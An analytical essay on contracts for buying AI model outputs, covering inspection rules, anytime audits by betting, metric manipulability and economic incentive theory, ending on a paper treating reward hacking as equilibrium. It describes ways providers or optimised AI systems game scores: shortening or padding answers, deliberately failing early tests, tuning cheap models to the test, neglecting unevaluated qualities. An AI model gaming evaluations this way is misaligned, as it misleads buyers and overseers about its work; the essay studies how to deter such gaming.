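Saig and colleagues calculated adaptive contracts from existing benchmark results, without trying them on a provider. The first set comes from AlpacaEval, which gives a model 805 prompts and compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The provider can use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o, all from 2023 or 2024. The free first score is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters, about 40 words. An inspection costs 30 cents and shows whether the answer beats GPT-4 Turbo's. An answer that beats it is worth $2 to the buyer.

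Under the best contract, the buyer inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that win the comparison. The buyer pays $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. The last row of this table is calculated from the rounded figures above it.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost per answer (cents) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Long answers | 79% | 90% | 89% |
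| Short answers that win | 22% | 39% | 46% |
| Long answers that win | 5% | 44% | 55% |
| Provider's profit per answer (cents) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

Each payment favors GPT-4o over a different model. GPT-4o is more likely than GPT-4o mini to write a short answer that wins, and more likely than GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a long one. Inspecting the long answers would give the buyer more information, but about nine in ten answers are long, so it would cost an average of 27 cents per answer instead of 3.

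Under the adaptive contract, the buyer gains $1.00 an answer, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract. The buyer spends about 8 cents an answer on pay and inspections to get GPT-4o's answers, which are worth $1.08. Without selective inspection, the buyer's best option is GPT-4o mini, whose answers are worth 88 cents on average and cost almost nothing. The provider gains too, because it would make almost no profit on GPT-4o mini.

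When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract did better in about 90% of the samples, mostly by 1.5% to 21%. It also did better when they made inspection up to five times cheaper or more expensive.

Selective inspection saves money only when the better evaluator is expensive, as a physician's reading would be for the hospital. Saig and colleagues describe both human inspection and the latest AI judges as very expensive, and their 30 cents is the cost of a human comparison. But AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, and its price list puts comparisons by GPT-4 models at around a cent each. Those judges agreed with the majority of human raters 68 to 69% of the time, slightly more often than a single human did. At a cent per inspection, by the figures above, inspecting every answer would cost the buyer about 3 cents in total, compared with 5 cents for the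 contract based on length.

### Paying for bug fixes

The other calculation uses SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in real software and unit tests check the result. The buyer wants GPT-5, which fixes 65% of the bugs. The most tempting of the five alternatives is GPT-5 mini, which fixes 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost (18 against 140, on the benchmark's own figures). If the buyer judged the model on one bug, it would have to pay about 2,350 for a success, which is the cost gap of 122 divided by the 0.052 difference in success rates.

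More tests make it easier to tell the models apart. In the main setup, the buyer tries the model on two bugs and can then pay to try it on eight more. The best policy depends on how much those eight extra tests cost. The amounts in this table are derived from the published success rates and running costs, in the same units.

| Cost of the eight further tests | The buyer inspects after | The contract pays only if | Average pay |
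|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 540 | Two successes | All ten succeed | 217 |
| About 540 to 3,400 | Two failures | The first two fail and the other eight succeed | 379 |
| Above about 3,400 | Nothing | The first two succeed | 797 |

The middle contract pays nothing for ten successes in a row, but it is the cheapest in that range. Eight straight successes are good evidence for GPT-5 whatever the first two results were, so the buyer can inspect after two initial failures rather than two initial successes. GPT-5 starts with two failures only 12% of the time and with two successes 42% of the time, so inspecting after two successes would cost more than three times as much.

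Economists have usually expected buyers to inspect poor results. Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, showed that in a variety of settings the best policy is to investigate whenever output falls below a certain level, with no randomness. That result rests on assumptions that Saig and colleagues drop, including that the provider dislikes risk. Without those assumptions, the buyer inspects the best results when inspection is cheap.

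Saig and colleagues also varied the number of tests, at a price of 125 per test. The cheapest combination they found was 3 initial tests and 17 further ones. For this combination, the same arithmetic gives an absurd contract that pays only if the first 3 tests fail and the next 17 all succeed. GPT-5 would get this result about once in 35,000 attempts, so the prize would have to be nearly 7 million. The contract therefore relies on rare, enormous payments, as random inspection does. A buyer with a limited budget would need a different contract, and perhaps a different number of tests.

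The contracts keep their simple form under weaker assumptions. Saig and colleagues made the test results correlated and, separately, added random noise to the score distributions. The best policy still used the second evaluation after at most one of the possible first scores. Correlation made the contracts more expensive because a second result that resembles the first adds little information.

### A provider who chooses whether to be inspected

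Under an adaptive contract, the provider can also manipulate the first score, which triggers the inspection. In the AlpacaEval contract, that score is the answer's length, which any provider can change with one line in the prompt.

Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could lengthen its answers if a contract relied heavily on length. Under this contract, however, a provider who made every answer long would earn 3 cents per answer, compared with 4.6 cents for using GPT-4o honestly. Shortening answers is far more profitable. An inspected answer earns 47 cents if it wins, so it needs a 6.4% chance of winning to be worth more than a long one. A model that kept every answer under 250 characters would earn more than honest GPT-4o if it won 9.8% of its comparisons.

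Short answers lose more often. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told models to be concise and compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 9.2% to 7.4%. If GPT-4o mini's rate fell in the same proportion as GPT-4 Turbo's, it would still win about 20% of the time. The provider would earn more than 9 cents an answer, twice the honest profit, from a model that costs almost nothing to run. The buyer would inspect every answer, and its gain would fall from $1.00 to less than a cent.

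A strict limit of 250 characters may hurt quality more than a request to be concise. But even at a win rate of 10%, the provider would earn slightly more by shortening its answers than by being honest, and the buyer would lose about 15 cents an answer. The provider could earn more still by padding the answers it expects would lose. Correcting the judge's bias towards long answers would make shortening even more profitable. Dubois and colleagues devised such a correction, which raised the win rate of the concise GPT-3.5 Turbo from 7.4% to 15.8%.

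The coding contract under which the buyer inspects after two failures has a similar weakness. A provider who knew which two bugs came first could deliberately fail them and become eight times as likely to win the prize. Saig and colleagues regard unit tests as hard to game because passing them generally requires a correct program, but that doesn't protect the buyer when the contract rewards failing some of them. The buyer could prevent this by requiring that pay never fall as results improve.

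Saig and colleagues' model, like their earlier one, leaves out gaming options such as "GPT-4o mini, under 250 characters". It allows only one inspection per answer, so it doesn't cover a buyer who wants a third opinion on a close call. It also assumes that the inspection result is beyond dispute. In practice, the buyer who commissions the inspection saves 47 cents by reporting that the answer lost, so the provider would want an independent inspector or access to the verdicts.

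## Contracts the buyer can end at any time

The batch contract that pays 60 cents if at least eight of ten answers pass works only because both sides know there will be ten answers. Most AI services have no fixed end. Subscribers can cancel, and pay-as-you-go customers can stop after any answer. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar show that this freedom can stop a fixed-term contract from working. They look for payments that favor the good model under every stopping rule, which is the buyer's policy for when to leave.

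### Leaving after a success or a failure

Suppose the buyer in the 10-cent example pays for each pass but leaves as soon as one answer passes. The buyer makes one payment, whichever model the provider uses. The target model passes 80% of the time, so it needs 1.25 attempts on average, which cost the provider 5 cents. The cheap model needs two attempts on average, which cost 2 cents. The provider therefore earns 3 cents more with the cheap model. A higher price per pass doesn't change this difference, because it raises both profits equally.

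A model's cost per success is its cost per answer divided by its pass rate. Paying per success fails with this buyer whenever the cheaper model also has the lower cost per success, which happens when the ratio of the two models' costs exceeds the ratio of their pass rates. Velasevic and colleagues check this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, on 50 software bugs from SWE-bench. Opus fixed 61% at $27.03 per attempt, and Sonnet fixed 50% at $8.05. Opus therefore cost 3.36 times as much per attempt and had a pass rate 1.22 times as high, so a fix cost $44.31 with Opus and $16.10 with Sonnet.

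The figures come from a public comparison of AI agents that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The 61% is the average of two runs that scored 54% and 68%, according to the comparison's results page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. The costs are API charges without caching discounts, so they only approximate what a provider spends. The condition holds for either run, and by a much wider margin for newer models. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 96.2% of bugs at $1.15 each and GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 93.0% at $0.04 each. But the condition fails for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at their high reasoning settings. Sonnet 4.5 costs $12.89 per fix and 3.7 Sonnet costs $14.41, so paying per success still favors the better model.

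A buyer who wants a single pass may not mind this failure much, because the condition that breaks the contract also makes the cheap model the less expensive way to get one. The buyer still loses time and any quality that the test does not measure.

Leaving after a failure causes a different problem. For a fixed number of pass-or-fail answers, the contract with the lowest expected pay gives a bonus only if every answer passes. If the buyer leaves at the first failure, the record always ends in a failure, so the provider never earns the bonus and can only limit its losses. The target model would last five answers on average and cost the provider 20 cents, while the cheap model would last two and cost 2 cents.

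Capping the length of the contract does not solve the problem. Velasevic and colleagues give an example with at most two answers. The good model costs $1 per answer and passes 75% of the time, while the bad one costs nothing and passes 25% of the time. The contract pays $2 if the buyer leaves after one answer and it passes, and $4 if the buyer leaves after two answers and both pass. This works if the buyer decides in advance how many answers to stay for. But if the buyer leaves when the first answer passes and otherwise stays for a second, the provider earns an average of 25 cents with the good model and 50 cents with the bad one.

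### Paying for the whole record

Under the contract with the lowest budget, the buyer pays a fixed sum on leaving if the record so far is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under the cheap model divided by its probability under the promised one. In the 10-cent example, each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each failure multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

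| Record | Probability with the target | Probability with the cheap model | Likelihood ratio | Does the provider earn the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Fail | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.50 | No |
| Pass, fail | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.56 | No |
| Pass, pass, fail | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.98 | Yes |

The order of the results makes no difference here, and the provider earns the sum if at least 66% of the answers pass.

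The formula for the sum is still the cost gap divided by the total variation distance, but the buyer now has to calculate it for every stopping rule it might use and take the largest result. If the buyer can ask for up to three answers, the sum is 23.0 cents. This result comes from the rule where the buyer leaves after two straight failures and otherwise asks for all three answers. A contract for exactly three answers would need 22.7 cents, so letting the buyer leave early adds only about 1%.

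A three-answer contract has 25 possible rules for when the buyer leaves, and a five-answer contract has 458,329, so checking every rule soon becomes impractical. The paper's algorithm works backwards from the last answer. At each possible record, it finds whether the buyer's leaving or staying gives the provider more reason to cheat. It then searches for the smallest sum that removes the incentive to cheat. For pass-or-fail scores, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of answers.

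The sum does not depend on how long the buyer stays, so a buyer who leaves after one passing answer owes 23 cents for it, more than twice the price in the single-answer contract. The paper assumes payment at the end for simplicity and suggests that discounts and refunds could convert that payment into monthly or per-use charges. A contract designed to minimize expected pay would vary the sum from one record to another.

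### How often an honest provider goes unpaid

This rule can leave an honest provider unpaid. In the three-answer example, every answer came from the target, but a buyer who leaves as soon as the record counts against the provider still pays nothing 36% of the time.

A more forgiving contract pays unless the likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold above 1. Ville's inequality limits an honest provider's risk of going unpaid to 1 divided by the threshold, no matter when the buyer leaves. But a higher threshold also means that cheap work gets paid for more often, so the payment has to be larger. In the example, a threshold of 2 raises the required payment from 23.0 cents to 39.6 cents and lowers the honest provider's risk from 36% to 23%. With a threshold of 2.5, no payment is large enough. A single failure gives a ratio of exactly 2.5, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so a buyer who leaves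 after one answer would pay for it whether it passed or not.

The range is even narrower for Opus and Sonnet. One failure gives a ratio of 0.50 / 0.39 = 1.28, so the threshold must be below 1.28 if the buyer can leave after one task. Opus fails the first task 39% of the time, and the buyer may leave at that point, so an honest provider always faces at least a 39% chance of working for nothing.

Longer records help. The theory lets one step be a month's work instead of a single task. Suppose that the buyer can leave only after 25 tasks. The pass rates and costs above then give these results for a one-month contract:

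| Threshold | Fixes needed out of 25 | Honest provider goes unpaid | Sum | Average pay with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 23% | $1,130 | $860 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 6% | $1,690 | $1,580 |
| 4 | 11 | 3% | $2,560 | $2,490 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.1% | $22,800 | $22,800 |

Running Opus costs $676 a month at the leaderboard's prices, so reducing the honest provider's risk from 23% to 6% raises its average profit from under $200 to about $900. A threshold of 20, the usual standard in statistics, is far too expensive because Sonnet would also earn the sum in 98% of months.

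Velasevic and colleagues calculated the budget needed for this pair under contracts of up to 25, 50, 100 and 200 tasks, which the buyer could end after any task. They compared each budget with the one needed if both sides knew the end date. The markup over that budget grew as the threshold became more lenient, and it was higher for longer contracts because the buyer had more chances to leave.

All these amounts depend on an 11-point gap in pass rates on 50 tasks. The two Opus runs differed by 14 points. If the buyer used only the run that scored 54%, the gap would shrink to 4 points and the sum would be far larger.

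### Betting against a promised average

To compute the likelihood ratio, the buyer must know both models' score distributions. For buyers who don't know these, the paper proposes an audit that needs only an average score that the provider promises. The audit adapts a method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*.

Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against the provider before each answer. After each score, the sceptic's money is multiplied by

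1 + stake × (promised average − score)

Suppose the provider promises a pass rate of 0.8 and the stake is 1. Each failure multiplies the sceptic's money by 1.8, and each pass multiplies it by 0.8. If the provider keeps its promise, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game is at most one in twenty. The contract pays unless the sceptic's money has passed the threshold when the buyer leaves.

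The guarantee holds even if the buyer checks the total after every answer and leaves at the worst moment for the provider. An ordinary significance test no longer has its stated error rate when the tester checks the data repeatedly and chooses when to stop, a problem that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*. The audit also works for graded scores, such as a judge's marks from 1 to 10.

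The choice of stake affects what the buyer pays. In the example, a stake of 1.875 gives multipliers of 0.625 and 2.5, the same as those of the likelihood ratio. For Opus and Sonnet, the matching stake is about 0.46, and stakes close to it raised the budget only slightly. The promised average is enough to run the audit, but finding the best stake and setting the sum also require knowing the cheap model's pass rate.

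*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) tests this kind of audit on a different form of cheating, in which providers report too many tokens. The auditor has access to the model's token probabilities and bets that the reported counts are too high. In simulations, it caught cheating providers within about 70 outputs. It flagged no honest providers in 150 audits of each of three models, with up to 100 outputs per audit. The stakes must be small enough that the auditor's money can never become negative, so the auditor first measured a safe level on 400 honest outputs.

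Zhang and colleagues use the same method in their test of paid reasoning effort but start by assuming the provider is cheating. The bettor's money grows each time the paid effort wins, and the test certifies the service once the money reaches $20, which limits the chance of certifying a cheat to 5%. In a controlled trial, the test certified every honest service and 3.7% of the downgraded ones. A contract based on this test would protect the buyer, but an honest provider would have no guarantee of passing. The audit in Velasevic and colleagues' contract protects the provider instead, and the buyer relies on the size of the payment to discourage cheating.

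Evidence from pass-or-fail scores also builds up slowly. A sceptic who bets the best stake against a provider that promises Opus but serves Sonnet would need roughly 120 tasks on average to reach $20.

An honest provider's average can also drift. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the same kind of puzzle on four dates in October and November 2026, its accuracy at high effort ranged from 89% to 97%. A reseller who had promised 97% would have broken the promise on some days without changing anything. Promising less would be safer, but it would make the audit less likely to catch the cheap model.

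### Other models and unprofitable terms

The theory compares only two policies, the promised one and one cheaper alternative. In one test, Velasevic and colleagues designed a contract of up to 25 tasks to favor Claude Sonnet 4.5 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both at high reasoning effort. The contract also favored Sonnet 4.5 over every other Claude model on the leaderboard, but a contract designed against one alternative doesn't always favor the promised model over the others.

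A contract can fail to deter a model that is worse and more expensive than the one it was designed to deter. In the paper's artificial example, the good model costs $1 an answer and passes 90% of the time, and the cheap one costs $0.50 and passes 40% of the time. The buyer can ask for up to three answers. The formula gives a payment of $2.90 for a record without failures. If the buyer leaves at the first failure, the provider loses an average of 59 cents with either model. With a model that cost $0.55 an answer and always failed, the provider would lose only 55 cents, because the buyer would leave after one answer.

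The provider would reject this contract if it expected the buyer to leave that way. The theorem guarantees that the promised model is at least as profitable as the cheap one, but the provider can lose money on either.

Switching models partway is a problem here, as it was with batches. In the 10-cent example, the provider earns the 23 cents if the first two answers pass, even if the third fails, so it can write the third with the cheap model at no risk. The buyer could again withhold the results, but many providers could run the same tests themselves.

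The paper also assumes that the buyer, alone or with other buyers, has enough bargaining power to set the terms, and it leaves out competition from other customers and providers. A provider with plenty of customers who pay by the token would have little reason to accept a contract under which one early failure can cost it the whole payment.

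## When a metric is accurate but easy to game

The contracts described so far deter a provider from using an ordinary cheaper model, but they may not deter it from using one it has tuned to score well on the buyer's test.

### A cheap model tuned to the test

In the 10-cent example, the cheap model costs 1 cent an answer and passes 50% of the time, while the target costs 4 cents and passes 80%. Suppose the provider trains the cheap model on problems like the buyer's and patches each draft until it handles the cases a test is likely to include. This raises the cost to 1.5 cents and the pass rate to 80%, but the code is no better on any other input. At 10 cents a pass, the provider earns 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 cents an answer with the tuned model, compared with 8 − 4 = 4 cents with the target.

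No payment can deter this. Because both models pass equally often, the tuned one stays 2.5 cents ahead at every price.

If tuning works slightly less well, a suitable contract exists but costs far more. With a tuned pass rate of 75%, the provider prefers the target when 0.8t − 4 ≥ 0.75t − 1.5, which gives t ≥ 50, so the price of a pass rises from 10 to 50 cents.

| Tuned model's pass rate | Price per pass needed (cents) | Average pay per answer (cents) |
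|---|---|---|
| 55% or less | 10 | 8 |
| 60% | 12.5 | 10 |
| 70% | 25 | 20 |
| 75% | 50 | 40 |
| 79% | 250 | 200 |
| 80% or more | No price works | – |

The buyer also has to know that the tuned model exists. If the buyer offers 10 cents because it knows only about the ordinary cheap model, a tuned model that reaches just 60% is enough to make the contract fail, since it earns the provider 4.5 cents.

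Every row uses the same test with the same metric fidelity, which is how closely the score tracks true quality on text that wasn't written to raise the score. The rows differ in manipulability, which is how far and how cheaply a provider can raise the score without raising true quality.

A buyer can therefore do better with a less accurate test. Suppose a second test is noisier, and the target passes only 70% of the time while the cheap model still passes 50%. Its problems are so varied that tuning raises the cheap model's pass rate only to 52%. The buyer pays 3 / 0.2 = 15 cents per pass, or an average of 10.5 cents an answer. The provider then earns 6.3 cents an answer with the tuned model and 6.5 with the target. If nobody could game either test, the first would be better because it costs only 8 cents an answer. But if the tuned model passes the first test 75% of the time, that test costs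 40 cents an answer, compared with 10.5 for the second.

A buyer who checks an evaluator against human ratings of past answers learns how accurate it is but not how easy it is to game, because the providers of those answers had no reason to game it.

### Paying for several qualities with one number

Economists have a general model of this problem, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the measure of performance covers them unequally. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced it with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, developed a version that describes any metric by its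 distortion, or how badly it matches what the employer values, and its risk, which comes from noise. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a short derivation without noise, and Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give the formula with noise included.

The provider chooses how much effort to put into each quality of the text. An amount a costs a²/2, so each further unit of effort costs more than the last. For each quality, a list f gives how much a unit of effort is worth to the buyer, and a list g gives how many points it adds to the score. The buyer pays a fixed fee plus a bonus rate, b, for every point.

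A unit of effort on a quality earns the provider b times that quality's entry in g. The provider adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so

effort on each quality = b × g for that quality

The buyer's values, f, do not affect this choice. The buyer can only adjust b, which scales all the efforts up or down together.

Write f·g for the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and |g|² for g·g. The noise in the score has variance σ², and r measures how much the provider dislikes risk. The surplus, which is the value of the text minus the costs of effort and risk, is then

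surplus = b(f·g) − b²(|g|² + rσ²)/2

It is largest when

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

and at that rate

surplus = (f·g)² / (2(|g|² + rσ²))

The fixed fee determines how the two sides split the surplus. Unlike the payments in the earlier contracts, it can be negative, so the provider might pay for the right to do the work.

Suppose a text has three qualities: accuracy, depth and empty polish. The buyer values the first two equally and the third not at all, so f = (1, 1, 0). A noiseless metric identical to f would produce a surplus of 1. The buyer can choose between two imperfect metrics. Metric A is noiseless and responds strongly to accuracy but weakly to depth. Metric B is noisy and responds less to accuracy than A does.

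| Metric | g (accuracy, depth, polish) | rσ² | Best bonus rate | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if polish earns nothing | (1, 0.2, 0) | 0 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| A, if polish also scores | (1, 0.2, 1) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| B | (0.6, 0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Metric A is much better than the other metric until providers learn that polish raises its score. The other metric becomes better when a unit of polish adds about 0.87 points to Metric A's score.

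The surplus is 0.35 when the buyer has noticed the polish and roughly halved the bonus rate. If the buyer leaves the rate at 1.15, the provider puts as much effort into polish as into accuracy, and the surplus falls to 0.03.

The buyer could not detect this problem from past data. Suppose that in a sample of ordinary answers, accuracy and depth vary independently and by the same amount, while polish hardly varies because nobody has had a reason to add any. The correlation with true quality is then 0.83 for metric A, whether or not polish raises the score, and 0.63 for metric B if r is 1. A buyer who picked the metric with the higher correlation would choose A whether or not polish raised the score, and would be wrong in one of those two cases.

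Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying that a metric is valuable if it induces valuable actions, which a high correlation with value does not guarantee. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price can move together because the business cycle affects both, but a bonus based on earnings still encourages managers to neglect the long run. Similarly, if every model writes good answers to easy prompts and poor answers to hard ones, an LLM judge's scores will track quality across prompts even if the judge cannot tell a careful answer from a padded one.

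In the surplus formula, the polish adds 1² = 1 to |g|², which lowers the surplus as much as noise with rσ² = 1 would. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark in a footnote that wasteful manipulation can affect the best incentives just as random error does. If the buyer averages over many answers, the noise shrinks and metric B's surplus rises from 0.40 towards 0.80, but metric A's stays at 0.35 because the provider polishes every answer.

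### When the best bonus is zero

The formula above treats the cost of each kind of effort as separate. In much of their paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that the worker has a single stock of attention, so spending more on one task leaves less for another. A 300-word limit on a medical summary has this effect, since each reassuring phrase takes up space that could list a drug and its dose.

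When a worker divides attention between tasks and only some of them can be measured, the best contract can be a flat fee. Consider a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The builder does not mind a certain amount of work and, under a flat fee, will divide it between speed and care as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on care, so the builder puts every hour into speed. The flat fee is better even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

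The tuned model leads to the same conclusion. When tuning reaches the target's 80% pass rate, the buyer cannot get the target with any payment per pass, but it can offer a flat cent per answer instead. Tuning would then raise the provider's costs by half a cent without raising its income, so the provider would run the ordinary cheap model. The buyer would get mediocre code for one cent an answer, which is better than paying 8 cents for mediocre code that passes the test.

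Strong bonuses have worked well in some businesses and badly in others. Gibbons recounts that Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised, and dropped the scheme in 1992 after mechanics talked customers into unnecessary work. But a company that fitted car windscreens raised its output when it switched from salaries to payment per windscreen. Gibbons attributes the difference to the job, since few jobs are as narrowly defined or as easy to check as fitting a windscreen. Writing code to a complete specification may be one of them, but writing a medical summary is not.

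A flat fee does not remove every reason to game the metric. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good results can lead to a higher salary or a better class later. A provider paid by the token has a similar motive if buyers use benchmark scores to choose their next supplier.

The best bonus also depends on what the provider cares about. Chaigneau (2026) shows that firms do best when they hire managers who personally favour the goals that are hard to measure, then offer them strong bonuses on the goals that are easy to measure. The managers' own preferences keep them from neglecting the hard-to-measure goals. A buyer of text could likewise offer a larger bonus per point to a provider that cares about its reputation for careful work.

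### Giving a gameable score less weight

A buyer might use scores to decide what rate each provider deserves. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this kind of decision for banks that use credit scores and search engines that rank websites. Applied to text, their model gives each provider a natural score, which it would get without trying to impress anyone, and a gaming ability. The buyer sets the rate at a constant plus β times the observed score. Each provider then inflates its score:

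observed score = natural score + m × β × gaming ability

The number m is the manipulability of the score. The buyer wants the rate to match the natural score as closely as possible.

Gaming harms the buyer because providers differ in how well they do it, so a high score may come from a good model or from skill at gaming. If all providers were equally good at gaming, the buyer could subtract the same inflation from every score and lose nothing. A larger β widens the differences between providers' gaming and makes the score less informative.

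Frankel and Kartik give the example of a score that should get a weight of 1 before anyone games it. Once the buyer uses that weight, providers start gaming the score, and it should get less weight. The buyer collects new data, changes the weight and sets off another round of gaming. The process can settle at a weight of 0.7, where the data that providers generate justify keeping that weight. But the buyer would do better with a lower weight, such as 0.6.

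The table below assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to natural score, with the rest of the model chosen so that the process settles at 0.7. The errors are mean squared errors, scaled so that ignoring the score gives an error of 1.

| Weight the buyer uses | Error | Weight the resulting data would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

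At 0.7, the buyer is already making the best use of the data it has, so a slightly lower weight by itself would barely reduce accuracy. But a lower weight also reduces gaming, which improves the data. The best weight is therefore always below the one where the process settles. In the example, most of the benefit comes from lowering the weight from 1 to 0.7, and lowering it further to the best weight improves accuracy by only about a tenth.

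The buyer has to keep the weight on the scores lower than the better data would justify. At a weight of 0.6, the scores would justify 0.76, but raising the weight to that level would bring the gaming back. Fixing the payment rule in advance commits the buyer to the lower weight. Competition makes this commitment harder to keep, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage to banks that don't, so Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to end up at a weight of 0.7.

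They count only the accuracy of the rates and ignore what providers spend on gaming. If providers pass that expense on in their prices, the buyer has a reason to choose an even lower weight.

### Contracts that tolerate some gaming

A buyer could instead look for a manipulation-proof contract, under which the provider never profits from gaming the metric. Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, works out when such a contract is the best choice. In the paper's model, an entrepreneur decides how hard to work, then sees the firm's profit and can secretly borrow money to make it look larger. A text provider is in the same position if it can run the buyer's judge on a draft and then pay to raise the score before submitting it.

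Whether the best contract leaves providers a reason to game the metric depends on how the cost of gaming grows. If each extra point costs the same to fake, the best contract leaves no reason. Suppose faking a point costs half a cent and the contract pays one cent more for an 8 than for a 7. A provider with a 7 would fake the extra point and end up half a cent better off. The buyer could instead pay half a cent more for a 7. The provider would then keep the same amount from every draft and have the same reason to write well, without spending money on faking.

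Such a contract can pay at most half a cent for each additional point, so on a scale from 1 to 10, the best answer earns at most 4.5 cents more than the worst. That may not be enough to pay for a better model. Paying more per point would not help, because the provider would inflate its scores, and the gap between what it keeps for good and bad answers, after the cost of gaming, would be no larger.

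If faking a larger increase in the score is disproportionately expensive, the buyer may do better to tolerate some faking. Suppose an answer can score low, middle or high, and faking a score one step higher costs 2 cents, while faking one two steps higher costs 6. The cheap model again costs 1 cent per answer, and the target model costs 4.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 60% | 5% | 35% |
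| Target | 10% | 5% | 85% |

A manipulation-proof contract can add at most 2 cents per step, so its highest possible payments are 0, 2 and 4 cents. The provider then receives an average of 3.5 cents using the target and 1.5 cents using the cheap model. This 2-cent difference is less than the 3-cent gap in costs, so the provider chooses the cheap model.

Now suppose the buyer pays 6 cents for a high score and nothing otherwise. Raising a low score to a high one costs the provider 6 cents, so it gains nothing by doing so. Raising a middle score to a high one costs only 2 cents, so the provider does this and keeps the other 4. After its costs, it makes 1.3 cents an answer with either model, which is just enough to make it willing to use the better one. The buyer gets the better model in exchange for accepting an inflated score on one answer in twenty.

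Lauzier proves quite generally that the best contract can tolerate manipulation. If higher scores are always stronger evidence of effort, and one further technical condition holds, this is true for at least one pattern of gaming costs. The theorem doesn't identify which real costs have that pattern. Lauzier also summarizes a 2007 result by Keith Crocker and Joel Slemrod. In their model of executive pay, small lies cost so little that only a completely flat payment prevents all lying, and a flat payment gives executives no reason to work.

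Tolerating gaming makes more sense when larger score increases cost the provider more, which is often not the case with generated text. An instruction to write in a confident tone costs the same whether it adds one point or three, and a provider can spread the expense of tuning a model over millions of answers. In that case, a provider can inflate a score by a lot as easily as by a little, and the buyer cannot rely on cost to keep bad answers from earning the top payment.

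Lauzier also proves that the best contract never pays less for a higher score, since a provider could then spoil a good answer for free to collect the larger payment. This rules out the bug-fixing contracts that rewarded two early failures.

### Deriving neglect from axioms

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that any AI system optimised against an evaluation will neglect the qualities the evaluation leaves out, whatever the training method or the evaluator's design. They call this neglect a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that developers could fix.

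They start from four modest axioms: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation has fewer, the system responds to the evaluation, and its resources are limited. They add a fifth, about tools, later. From the first four they prove that the system puts less effort than would be ideal into every unevaluated quality. The system gives an unevaluated quality only a fraction of its true weight and gives every evaluated quality a larger fraction, so with a fixed budget, effort moves from the unevaluated qualities to the evaluated ones.

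But those weights come from a separate assumption about behaviour, and the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. Wang and Huang suppose that the system follows a mixture of the buyer's true objective and the score, and that the unevaluated qualities have no effect on the score at all. The evaluation can have fewer dimensions than the text without ignoring any quality, because a single number can depend on all of them. In the three-quality example, a noiseless metric of (1, 1, 0) produces one score per answer and the full surplus of 1. Neglect follows when the score gives the wrong weight to a quality, and a buyer has to establish whether each metric does so.

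The theorem also does not determine the size of the loss. Suppose accuracy and depth matter equally, only accuracy affects the score, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. A system that gives half its weight to the score puts 80% of its effort into accuracy, and the buyer loses 5% of the achievable value. If the system gives the score nine-tenths of the weight, it puts 99% of its effort into accuracy, and the buyer loses 23%.

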